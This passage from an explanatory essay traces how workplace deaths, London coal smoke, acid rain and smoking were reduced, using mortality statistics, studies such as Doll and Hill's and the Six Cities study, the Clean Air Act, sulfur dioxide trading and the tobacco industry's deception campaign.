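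Deaths in American mining fell from an average of 3,329 a year in 1911–1915 to 89 a year in 1996–1997, while the workforce shrank from about a million to 356,000. If the smaller workforce had faced the old risk, about 1,170 miners a year would still have died, so most of the fall from 1,170 to 89 happened because mining became safer. Mechanization, surface mining and the law all contributed. Machines also brought new dangers, and the CDC notes that deaths involving machinery in underground coal mines did not decline as deaths from other causes did.

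Some dangerous work has moved to other countries, where the deaths do not appear in American or British statistics. On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. That is about nine times the number who die in work accidents in Britain each year. The following month, brands and trade unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers then inspected more than 1,600 factories. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises.

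Like workers' compensation, the Accord gave companies with money a reason to care about accidents they had been able to ignore. But it was signed only after a catastrophe, so it is a weak example of step-by-step correction. Relocation is probably not the main reason workplace deaths fell in rich countries. Clothing manufacture was never among their deadliest trades, and in Britain the Warwick estimate of 60% also covers jobs lost to automation and changes in what people bought. Sudden deaths fell by far more than half, and reform probably caused a substantial part of that fall, though its share is much less certain than the fall itself.

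### Deaths that come decades later

Occupational disease has a much worse record. HSE's *Health and safety at work Summary statistics for Great Britain 2025* (2025) estimates that 13,000 deaths a year are linked to past exposure at work, mostly to chemicals or dust. That is about a hundred times the number of fatal accidents.

Asbestos is the clearest example. Builders, shipyards and factories used this mineral for insulation and fireproofing, and its fibers can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that typically takes decades to develop. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931 but did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. Annual deaths from mesothelioma rose about tenfold between 1974 and 2012, while the rate of fatal accidents fell steeply. In 2024 the disease killed 2,146 people, compared with an average of 2,508 a year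 in 2011–2020. HSE expects the decline to continue, but this 14% fall is well short of the 50% needed to count the harm as corrected.

The premium example shows why making employers pay did so little to prevent diseases that take decades to kill. Suppose the owner can spend $1,000 a year on ventilation that prevents one death a year, but each death would come 35 years after the exposure. At the 5% interest rate that Fishback and Kantor use, a payment of $1,840 in 35 years costs only about $334 today, so the ventilation loses money even if everyone agrees on what caused the disease and the company still exists to pay. In practice, the first compensation laws mainly covered accidents. California began adding occupational diseases in 1915, but only 23 states covered any of them by 1939, and some still covered none in the 1950s.

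Mesothelioma is also unusually easy to trace to asbestos, because it rarely has any other cause. Asbestos causes lung cancer too, but so does smoking, so researchers can estimate how many lung cancers asbestos causes but can't identify most of the victims.

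## City smoke and acid rain: changing fuels and capping emissions

Coal smoke killed people in British cities for generations, mostly through bronchitis, pneumonia and heart disease. Because these diseases also have other causes, it was usually impossible to tell whether smoke had caused a particular death. In December 1952, however, smoke killed so many Londoners within a few days that the rise in deaths was clear from routine death records.

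### Counting the dead of December 1952

From December 5 to 9, cold air under high pressure trapped the smoke of London's coal fires in a dense fog. The Ministry of Health's *Smoke-Laden Fog* (1952), a statement issued ten days after the fog lifted, reported that pathologists were doing two to five times the usual number of autopsies for the season. Registered deaths in Greater London rose as follows:

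| Week ended | Deaths registered | Compared with week ended December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| November 29 | 1,902 | −160 |
| December 6 | 2,062 | – |
| December 13 | 4,703 | +2,641 |
| December 20 | 3,138 | +1,076 |
| December 27 | 2,234 | +172 |

Logan, the chief medical statistician at the General Register Office, published the first careful estimate of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected) in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*. Using the week ended December 6 as the baseline, he calculated 2,641 + 1,076 = 3,717 excess deaths over the next two weeks. Using the average for the same two weeks in the previous five years, he calculated 4,075, because London had 7,841 deaths when about 3,766 were expected. His final estimate was about 4,000.

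The fog almost certainly caused these deaths. In the week when deaths in Greater London rose by 2,641, deaths in the other large towns of England and Wales, with 14 million people between them, rose by 164. In central London, weekly deaths from bronchitis rose from 76 to 704. Some later accounts give less reliable numbers. The European Environment Agency's *Smoke control in the United Kingdom* gives 4,700 "additional deaths", which looks like the total for the worst week, including people who would have died anyway.

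The later estimate of about 12,000 covers a longer period. Logan counted deaths only up to December 20, but deaths stayed high all winter. Hansard's *Hospitals deaths and admissions*, part of the official record of Parliament, gives 15,114 deaths in the five weeks to January 3, compared with 9,125 a year earlier. Between December 21 and the end of February, London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks of the previous winter. Adding these to Logan's 4,000 gives roughly 12,000.

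The government attributed the later deaths mainly to influenza, but influenza probably killed too few people to account for most of them. There was certainly some influenza. The Medical Officer of Health for Leyton, in east London, described a widespread outbreak that lasted two and a half months. In one London general practice, about 6% of patients caught it that winter, and about 0.2% of influenza patients typically died. Applied to 8.6 million people, those rates give about 1,030 deaths. If both rates were twice as high, influenza would have killed about 4,100 people, still only half of the excess.

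The estimate of 12,000 is also flawed because it treats the previous winter as normal. Hansard (1952) records that London had 2,062 deaths in the week ended December 6, compared with 1,543 in the same week of 1951. The fog had only just begun, so most of the 519 additional deaths must have had other causes. If that difference had continued for ten weeks, it would account for about 5,200 of the 8,275 later deaths. Logan also noticed that deaths rose around New Year in the other large towns, which had not had London's fog. The smog may well have killed more than 4,000 people, but 12,000 looks like an upper limit.

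### From reluctance to the Clean Air Act

People had been complaining about London's smoke for three centuries. *The long-term human capital and health impacts of a pollution reduction programme* (Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen, 2024) mentions a 1661 treatise addressed to Charles II which suggested that smoke shortened Londoners' lives. Smoke laws passed from the late nineteenth century onwards achieved little. According to *The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality* (Fukushima, 2021), their wording was vague and they exempted houses. Lawmakers knew they could not control smoke without dealing with households, but people of every class loved their open fires.

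Governments were also reluctant to look into it. A smog in 1948 killed about 300 people, but the health ministry thought an extensive investigation unnecessary, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Early in 1952 the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, said he did not believe remedies were needed. Fouquet (2015) finds that in several episodes of British history, governments passed environmental laws when people pushed them to, but the laws tended to be weak and poorly enforced.

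After the 1952 smog, the government appointed a committee under the engineer Sir Hugh Beaver, which recommended cutting smoke in heavily populated areas by about 80% within 10 to 15 years. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative member of Parliament, then introduced his own bill, and the government promised a replacement, which became the Clean Air Act of 1956.

The Act had two main parts. The first banned dark smoke from chimneys throughout the country. Inspectors judged how dark the smoke was by comparing it with a chart of grey shades. The ban had many exemptions, and industries could have up to seven years to comply.

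The second part let local councils create *smoke control areas*, where chimneys could not emit smoke of any color. A council surveyed a district, proposed a boundary and a starting date, advertised both and sent the plan to the housing ministry for approval. It had to give at least six months' notice. In the towns that Fukushima and colleagues studied, the starting date came an average of 16 months after the council submitted its plan. Enforcement needed no instruments, since anyone could see a smoking chimney. The maximum fine was £10, about a week's pay for a male manual worker.

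Households could comply by burning smokeless fuel, such as anthracite or manufactured coke. If an older house needed a new grate or stove, the council refunded at least 70% of the cost, and central government paid four sevenths of the refund. At 70%, a £50 conversion cost the owner £15, the council £15 and central government £20. New houses and factories did not qualify for the refund.

Open fires were popular, so the Act largely let people keep them. People burned a different fuel, and somebody else paid for most of the alterations. This approach also explains why the Act did not address sulfur dioxide. Smokeless fuel contains about as much sulfur as ordinary coal, and the government thought that removing sulfur dioxide was impossible.

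Parliament acted less than four years after the smog, but only in response to a catastrophe, as with the factory safety Accord in Bangladesh. The councils' use of the Act is better evidence of step-by-step correction. They cleared one district at a time over many years, and Parliament raised the fine in 1968. But by 1973 only about half of England's local authorities had created any smoke control areas. From the mid-1960s the government refused some applications from places with less alarming air because it feared that a shortage of smokeless fuel would raise the price.

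### How much the Act did

Between 1956 and 1990, London's smoke fell from about thirty times the level the World Health Organization considers safe to just above it. This fall easily passes the threshold of one half for a corrected harm. The Act's share of the fall is much harder to determine. One weather record, from Brixton in south London, shows foggy days becoming less common after about 1890, long before any effective law. Households were also gradually moving from coal to gas and electricity.

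Fukushima tried to isolate the effect of smoke control areas in 58 large English towns outside London between 1957 and 1973. The towns that adopted them were more polluted, more populous and poorer to begin with than those that didn't, so she compared winter with summer in the same town and year. A ban on smoky heating should reduce smoke in winter and do little in summer, while a factory closure would reduce it all year. She found that the areas cut winter smoke sharply, had no effect in summer, and accounted for 18% of the total fall in smoke over the period.

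That figure probably underestimates the whole Act's effect. It leaves out the national ban on dark smoke and households that changed fuel before their area's starting date. By 1973 smoke control areas covered only about 35% of the land in these towns. But a move to gas heating would also reduce smoke mainly in winter, so if gas spread fastest in the same districts, the method would attribute some of that reduction to the Act.

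Gas seems unlikely to explain much of the result, though. Only about 17% of urban households had central heating by 1966, half of the systems in use in 1970 still burned coal, and North Sea gas production didn't begin until 1967. Fukushima and colleagues also compared monitoring stations inside smoke control areas with stations that were never inside one, and found that smoke fell by about 18% once an area was in force. (This is the fall at a particular place, so it matches the earlier 18% only by coincidence.) Sulfur dioxide barely changed. It should have fallen too if households had been switching to gas, which contains very little sulfur. The result looks much more like households burning smokeless coal because the council required it.

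Cleaner air helped babies in particular. Fukushima estimates that each microgram-per-cubic-meter drop in smoke prevented about 0.04 infant deaths per 1,000 births. Smoke from all causes fell by nearly 200 micrograms per cubic meter, which implies about 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, or some 70% of the decline in infant mortality in these towns. If smoke control areas caused 18% of the reduction in smoke, they explain roughly an eighth of the decline in infant deaths. Fukushima and colleagues also found that babies conceived after an area came into force were about 60 grams heavier at birth and grew up to be nearly a centimeter taller, but they found no effect on years of education.

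Better health may also have made smoke less deadly. Hanlon (2024), in *London Fog*, compared London deaths from 1866 to 1965 with the dates of the city's fogs. He found that pollution was a major cause of death throughout the period and was especially dangerous in combination with certain infectious diseases. As those diseases became rarer, the same amount of smoke would have killed fewer people, so medicine and sanitation account for some of the fall in deaths from smoke.

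City smoke still seems to qualify as a corrected harm. The measured share of 18% is modest, but it covers only one part of the Act. British air remained harmful, however. Mosley, in *Clearing the air*, cites an estimate of 40,000 deaths a year from modern urban pollution, mostly nitrogen dioxide and tiny particles from diesel vehicles.

### Finding the deaths on ordinary days

The 1952 smog drew attention to extreme days. Dialogue Earth's *The truth about London's killer fog* notes that everyday smoke killed thousands more people each year than such crises did, and that this was largely overlooked at the time.

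One way to look for these deaths is a *time-series study*, which compares daily or weekly deaths in a city with the pollution at the time. This works well for fogs, but it cannot easily show how much life the victims lost, because some may have been so ill that they would have died within days anyway. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* reports that a British government committee assumed an average loss of two to six months per death.

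A *cohort study* instead follows the same people for years and compares those who breathe dirtier air with those who breathe cleaner air. The most influential is the Harvard Six Cities study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues published in 1993. They recruited 8,111 adults in six American cities, recorded each person's smoking, weight, education and exposure to dust at work, and tracked who died over the next 14 to 16 years. Average levels of fine particles ranged from 11 micrograms per cubic meter in Portage, Wisconsin, to about 30 in Steubenville, Ohio. After adjusting for these personal differences, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville than in Portage.

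This result was alarming because 30 micrograms is far below the level in a London fog. The obvious objection was that the study had thousands of people but only six cities, so Steubenville might have differed from Portage in some other way that nobody had recorded. Industry groups demanded the data, and an independent team reanalyzed it for the Health Effects Institute, which the government and carmakers fund jointly, and reached essentially the same result. A much larger study of American adults in 151 metropolitan areas had also found more deaths where there were more particles, though the difference was smaller.

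British studies show that the effects can last for decades. *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales* (Hansell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) studied 367,658 people and estimated the pollution where each had lived. For every extra 10 micrograms of smoke per cubic meter in 1971, the odds of dying more than thirty years later were about 2% higher. *Evaluating the long-term consequences of air pollution in early life* (Phillips, Osmond and colleagues, 2018) found that districts where households burned more coal in 1951–52 had higher death rates between 1993 and 2012. This is weaker evidence because it compares places rather than people, and coal-burning districts may have been unhealthy for other reasons.

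### How sulfur dioxide trading works

The United States also had a problem with sulfur dioxide, the gas that Britain had decided to leave alone. *Long-Term Emissions Trends* reports that American emissions rose by 210% between 1900 and 1970. Much of the gas came from coal-burning power plants with tall chimneys. It drifted for hundreds of miles and fell as acid rain, which killed fish in Northeastern lakes. Through the 1980s, Midwestern power companies and the miners of high-sulfur coal helped block new controls. Congress passed them in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

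The law set a *cap*, a limit on the combined emissions of all the power plants. The first phase began in 1995 with 110 of the dirtiest plants, and in 2000 the second extended the program to nearly all sizable fossil-fuel plants. By 2010 the cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

Each year EPA issued *allowances* equal to the cap, mostly free and in proportion to the fuel a plant had burned in the mid-1980s. At the end of the year, a plant had to give up one allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide it had emitted. Before then, its owner could buy allowances from other companies or sell any it didn't need. EPA had already let oil refiners trade lead credits in a similar way.

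Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the government wants to halve the total. Plant A can cut up to 8,000 tons for $100 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B needs equipment that costs $500 for each ton cut. The government gives each plant 5,000 allowances.

| | Each plant must cut 5,000 tons | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A cuts | 5,000 tons for $0.5 million | 8,000 tons for $0.8 million |
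| Plant B cuts | 5,000 tons for $2.5 million | 2,000 tons for $1.0 million |
| Total emissions | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons |
| Total cost | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |

With trading, A emits 2,000 tons and has 3,000 spare allowances, which B needs. If they agree on $300 per allowance, B pays A $900,000. B spends $1.9 million altogether instead of $2.5 million, while A makes $100,000 instead of spending $500,000. Both are $600,000 better off, and total sulfur dioxide emissions are the same as without the trade. The regulator doesn't need to know which plant can cut emissions cheaply, because the owners know and have a reason to act on it.

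Owners can also save unused allowances for later years, which is called *banking*. Many plants cut emissions more than they had to in the first phase because they expected allowances to become scarcer in the second. Owners could not borrow allowances from future years, so reductions could come earlier than required but not later.

None of this would work if plants could misreport their emissions, so the law required companies to measure sulfur dioxide continuously with instruments in the chimneys and send the readings to EPA. A plant without enough allowances paid an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost allowances from the following year. In the example, cheating would cost B at least four times as much as cleaning up.

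One weakness of trading is that a cap on total emissions does not control where they occur. If B is next to a large city and A is in the desert, the trade makes the air worse for more people. Separate local air standards limited this problem but did not remove it.

### What the program achieved, and where it stands

The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Power plants' SO2 emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25%. Estimates of how much trading cut costs, compared with more rigid rules, range from 15% to 90%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly which rules Congress would have chosen instead.

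The program cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, and its estimated benefits were between $59 billion and $116 billion. About nine tenths of the benefits came from better human health. Sulfur dioxide turns into fine particles in the air, and the Six Cities study and its successors had shown that these particles kill people. Benefits to lakes and forests came to only about $0.5 billion, which alone might barely have covered the program's costs. Congress had acted mainly to protect the lakes, so the law's greatest success was largely unintended.

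Some of the reduction would have happened anyway. Congress deregulated the railroads in 1980, and freight rates fell. Midwestern plants could then afford low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, and some were already switching before the cap took effect. This makes the program look cheaper and more effective than it was. But trading let plants take full advantage of the cheap coal, whereas an earlier federal rule had in effect made new plants install *scrubbers*, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, whatever coal they burned.

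The market did not last. In 2005 EPA issued a stricter rule for the eastern states that relied on the same allowances, and their prices rose sharply. A court found the rule unlawful in 2008. The 2011 replacement created separate allowances and limited trading between states, and the original allowances soon became almost worthless. The later rules, a 2012 limit on mercury and other toxic pollutants, and competition from cheap natural gas caused most of the subsequent fall in emissions.

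The 1990 cap remains in the statute, so EPA cannot abolish it by regulation, but it has little practical effect because it allows 8.95 million tons a year and power plants emitted less than one million in 2023. The executive branch can loosen most of the limits that matter now. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants for two years from a recent tightening of the mercury rule, and EPA moved to repeal the tightening. EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles could matter even more, since preventing such deaths accounted for most of the 1990 program's estimated benefits.

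## Smoking: proving the cause and cutting demand

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette, so deaths from smoking rose slowly, unlike the sudden jump in deaths during the London smog of 1952. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Many people attributed the rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. German studies published in 1939 and 1943 had already found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but English-speaking researchers took little notice of them until much later.

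Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, explains why the delay was so misleading. Lung cancer incidence among smokers rises with roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since they started. At the fourth power, someone who has smoked for 40 years has about 16 times the risk of someone who has smoked as heavily for 20. Cigarette smoking was rare among British men until the First World War and among women until about thirty years later. Most men who were 70 in 1940 had not smoked before they were 40, and few women had smoked at all, so death rates for that year gave little idea of what a lifetime of smoking would do.

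### Asking patients, then following doctors

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began with a *case-control study*, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the method. Interviewers questioned 2,475 hospital patients, 709 of whom had confirmed or probable lung cancer. Doll and Hill matched each lung cancer patient with a patient of the same sex and similar age who had a different illness. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

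Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 (99.7%) were smokers, compared with 622 (95.8%) of the 649 men without it. These shares are close because nearly every man of that generation had smoked, so the odds show the difference more clearly. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the cancer patients and 23 among the others, a ratio of 14. That ratio is imprecise because it depends on just two non-smokers with cancer, but the cancer patients also smoked more heavily. Among them, 26% smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

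Sick people might exaggerate a habit they blame for their illness. Doll and Hill could check for this because some patients who were thought to have lung cancer when interviewed turned out not to have it. Those patients' smoking resembled that of the comparison group. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar American study the same year. *Can yesterday’s smoking research inform today’s shiftwork research* quotes Wynder as later recalling that their paper included no statistical testing because the risks were so large.

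In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors to ask how much they smoked, then tracked deaths among the 40,701 who sent usable replies. Because the doctors had reported their smoking in advance, a later diagnosis could not bias their answers. Over the first four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 and over died, 84 of them from lung cancer.

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
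|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 |
| Light smokers | 47 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 |
| Heavy smokers (25 or more cigarettes a day) | 166 |

*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports deaths among 34,439 of the male doctors over fifty years, to 2001. Smoking was significantly related to deaths from 11 of the 13 kinds of cancer that an international agency had classed as liable to be caused by it. There was no overall relationship between smoking and the 638 deaths from cancers for which the agency had found only sparse or inconsistent evidence. If smokers had just been frailer than other people, they should have died more often from those cancers too.

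### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, pointed out that nobody had assigned people to smoke at random. He suggested that some people might inherit both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. This objection, an example of confounding, was reasonable in principle, and strictly speaking only a randomized trial lasting most of a lifetime could have ruled it out.

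The size of the risk made Fisher's idea very hard to defend. If heavy smokers die of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers and smoking is not the cause, the hidden gene must be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. A gene that 5% of non-smokers carried would have to be present in about 120% of heavy smokers, which is impossible. Jerome Cornfield and five other researchers made the general argument in 1959. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes their conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

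*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that researchers in the 1950s rejected Fisher's hypothesis mainly because lung cancer had become common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in the population's genes to explain. The most direct test was not published until 1996. It compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer in the smokers. Peto's 1976 article reviewed a book by the physicist P. R. J. Burch, who still claimed to have shown that smoking was not the main cause of lung cancer.

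### The Surgeon General's committee

Britain's Royal College of Physicians published a report against smoking in 1962. U.S. Surgeon General Luther Terry let the tobacco companies object to candidates for a committee on smoking before he appointed its members. According to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014), the committee reviewed some 7,000 articles and consulted more than 150 people. Terry released its report on Saturday, January 11, 1964, to get into the Sunday newspapers.

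The committee listed five criteria: a strong association, consistent results across studies, exposure that came before the disease, an association specific to that disease, and coherence with other knowledge of the disease. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, found that the committee gave the most weight to strength and coherence, gave less to consistency, and apparently did not apply timing and specificity to some cancers at all. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In the combined cohort studies, male smokers died of lung cancer at nearly 11 times the rate of nonsmokers. The committee declined to say that smoking caused bladder or esophageal cancer, where the associations were weaker.

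### The industry's campaign

By then the cigarette companies had been disputing the evidence for ten years. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On January 4, 1954, they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee funded many genuine scientists, but much of their work had little to do with whether smoking caused disease.

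The companies' internal files, which lawsuits later made public, differ from their public statements. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with what the public already knew. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy as creating doubt about the health charge without denying it.

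The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. In 2006, after a long trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to the young. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. But it had already ruled that the racketeering law did not let the government recover past profits, so the main penalty was that the companies had to publish corrective statements. They began doing so in late 2017, nearly 64 years after the *Frank Statement*.

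It is hard to measure how much the campaign delayed reform. American cigarette consumption per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, then recovered and peaked in 1963. The campaign may explain the recovery, but smokers were also addicted, and many switched to filter cigarettes that the companies promoted as safer.

### Raising the price

Cigarette taxes have the best evidence of any way to reduce smoking. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in purchases for each 1% rise in price. For cigarettes in rich countries, estimates cluster around −0.4, so a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 4%. Roughly half of the reduction comes from fewer people smoking and half from smokers buying less.

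Suppose a pack costs $8, including $3 of tax, and a city's smokers buy a million packs a year. If the government adds $2 to the tax and shops pass all of it on, the price rises by 25% and sales fall by about 10%, to 900,000 packs. Tax revenue still rises, from $3 million to $4.5 million. A finance ministry can therefore gain from the same tax increase as the health ministry, at least until sales fall much further. Smokers who don't quit pay the extra tax, and they are disproportionately poor.

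A cigarette tax does little to reduce smoking if it doesn't raise the price smokers pay. China raised its cigarette tax in 2009, but the state tobacco monopoly absorbed most of the increase. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* estimates that the 2009 increase reduced consumption by only 1.3%, while a later increase, which did raise shop prices, reduced it by 10%.

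Smuggling is the usual objection to high taxes. In Australia, illegal shops now sell cigarettes at prices last seen in the late 1990s, yet national figures show that smoking is still falling. Chapman (2026), in *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again*, notes that many Australians assume the cheap cigarettes are making it rise. They may well be slowing the decline. American states generally tax cigarettes much less than Australia does. The American Cancer Society's *Strong Tobacco Control in US Averts 4M Deaths from Lung Cancer* reports that the state tax is still under $2 a pack in 27 states.

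### Warnings, restrictions, lawsuits and treatment

The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that cigarettes "may be hazardous" to health. Large pictures of harms such as diseased lungs attract more attention, but their estimated effect on smoking is modest. A simulation in *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* suggests that if the United States had introduced them in 2012, 12.3% of adults would have smoked in 2022 instead of 13.6%.

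Partial advertising bans have worked poorly, because companies move their money to whatever remains legal. The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in 1971 may have backfired at first. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials also had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and consumption per adult fell. Most of the free messages disappeared with the commercials, and consumption rose again for a couple of years. Comparisons between countries suggest that bans covering nearly all forms of promotion do reduce smoking.

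Smoke-free laws were meant mainly to protect people who don't smoke. Early reports overstated their benefits. In Helena, Montana, hospital admissions for heart attacks fell by 40% during a six-month ban in 2002, but only from about 40 cases to 24. A study of nine Scottish hospitals is more convincing. It found that admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell by 17% in the year after Scotland's 2006 ban, compared with 4% in England, which had no ban yet. A 2016 Cochrane review found inconsistent evidence on whether these laws also lead smokers to quit.

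For forty years, tobacco companies won nearly every lawsuit that individual smokers brought. They argued that the smoker had chosen the risk, and that nobody could prove what had caused one person's cancer. From 1994, American states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. A state did not have to show which of its patients smoking had made ill, so it could in effect sue on behalf of statistical victims. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoons, and close the Tobacco Institute. They covered the cost largely by raising prices, so the settlement acted much like a national tax. *Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality* (Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of the later fall in smoking, from 23.2% of adults in 2000 to 20.6% in 2008, to tobacco control, especially the price increases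 of 1998 and 1999.

The evidence is clearest for treatment, because researchers can assign smokers to it at random. Cochrane's 2023 review of these trials estimated that about 6 in 100 people who try to quit without medication stop smoking for at least six months, compared with about 9 using a single nicotine product such as a patch and about 14 using the drug varenicline or a nicotine vape. Even the best treatments usually fail on a given attempt, and many smokers never use them, so treatment has probably contributed less to the national decline in smoking than prices have.

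Programs that combine several of these measures also seem to work. California has paid for anti-smoking advertising and local programs since 1989, and *Smoking and healthcare expenditure reductions associated with the California Tobacco Control Program* estimates that each dollar of spending per person (in 2010 prices) reduced consumption by about two thirds of a pack per person. Two other studies it uses for comparison estimated 0.48 and 0.71 packs. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined 71 countries and found no significant change in the global trend in cigarette consumption after governments adopted this international treaty in 2003. That is weak evidence against the measures themselves, because a government can sign the treaty without raising tobacco taxes.

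### Eight million deaths averted

The best-known estimate of what tobacco control achieved comes from Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*. They used national surveys from 1965 to 2009 to reconstruct the smoking history of each American birth cohort since 1864, including the ages at which people started and quit. They then combined national death rates with studies of how much smoking raises the risk of death to estimate separate death rates for people who had never smoked, current smokers and former smokers. Finally, they estimated how many people would have smoked if tobacco control had never begun, and applied the same death rates to that hypothetical population.

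A much simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose 1,000 in every 100,000 people of a certain age die each year, 40% of people that age smoke, and smokers die at 2.5 times the rate of non-smokers. The death rates per 100,000 are then 625 for non-smokers and about 1,563 for smokers. If 50% would have smoked without tobacco control, about 1,094 per 100,000 would have died. Smoking would have caused about 469 of those deaths, and tobacco control prevented about 94, a fifth of the 469.

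Holford and colleagues estimate that smoking caused 17.7 million deaths between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8.0 million, or 31% of the 25.7 million that would otherwise have occurred. The people whose deaths were prevented gained an average of 19.6 years of life. Life expectancy at age 40 rose by 7.8 years for men and 5.4 for women over the period, and Holford and colleagues attribute 2.3 and 1.6 of those years, respectively, to tobacco control.

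Smoking usually kills after a long delay, so the share of smoking deaths averted was only 11% in the first decade and reached 48% in 2004–2012. Most of the deaths that smokers avoided by quitting in 1965 would have happened in the 1980s or later.

The published range for the total, 7.4 to 8.3 million, is surprisingly narrow. The lower and upper scenarios for smoking without tobacco control all assume that smoking would have stayed very common. Moolgavkar and colleagues, an overlapping team that studied only lung cancer, built a scenario of this kind. They took quitting rates from people born in 1900–1904, who had known little about the dangers for most of their lives, and applied them to later generations. For men, they also kept the rate of starting at the level of those born soon after 1904. This method therefore counts nearly all of the later decline in smoking as an effect of tobacco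 control, whatever caused it.

This is less of a flaw because the researchers use "tobacco control" to mean more than laws and taxes. Kenneth Warner, one of Holford's co-authors, defines it in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) as all private, voluntary and public efforts to reduce the toll of smoking. A man who quit in 1965 because he had read about the Surgeon General's report counts, and so does one whose doctor nagged him into quitting. Some of these people would presumably have quit without any organized effort, as Americans became better educated and more interested in their health. If they accounted for half of the benefit, deliberate reform would still have prevented 4 million deaths.

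Other estimates show how much the baseline matters. For lung cancer alone, the American Cancer Society's researchers projected earlier trends forward and estimated that 3.9 million American deaths were averted between 1970 and 2022. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* counts only from the year when deaths peaked, 1990 for American men and 1997 for women, and finds about 920,000 averted up to 2017. Moolgavkar and colleagues' six models gave between 702,000 and 888,000 for 1975–2000. These estimates cover different periods, but they also make different assumptions about how many people would otherwise have died. In *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012) attribute at most 14% of the total gain in life expectancy since 1960 to tobacco control, about half of Holford's share, though Holford's figure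 covers only life after 40. However, Holford's figure of 8 million is probably an underestimate, because the model used risks for smokers measured in 1999 that were probably too low, as 2 Minute Medicine points out.

The total could be wrong by millions, but smoking still counts as a corrected harm in the United States. The evidence on prices does not depend on any such scenario, and it is hard to think of another reason smoking would have fallen so far while cigarettes remained legal, addictive and heavily advertised.

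### Smoking, vaping and sales bans in 2026

In the United States, 9.1% of adults smoked in 2025, down from 42.4% in 1965, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). It cites data from a government survey that continued after cuts to the federal smoking office. In the United Kingdom the figure was 9.8%, according to ONS's *Adult smoking habits in the UK*, compared with 20.2% in 2011 and about 45% in Britain in 1974. Progress elsewhere has been slower. The World Health Organization estimates that about a fifth of the world's adults used some form of tobacco in 2024, down from about a third in 2000.

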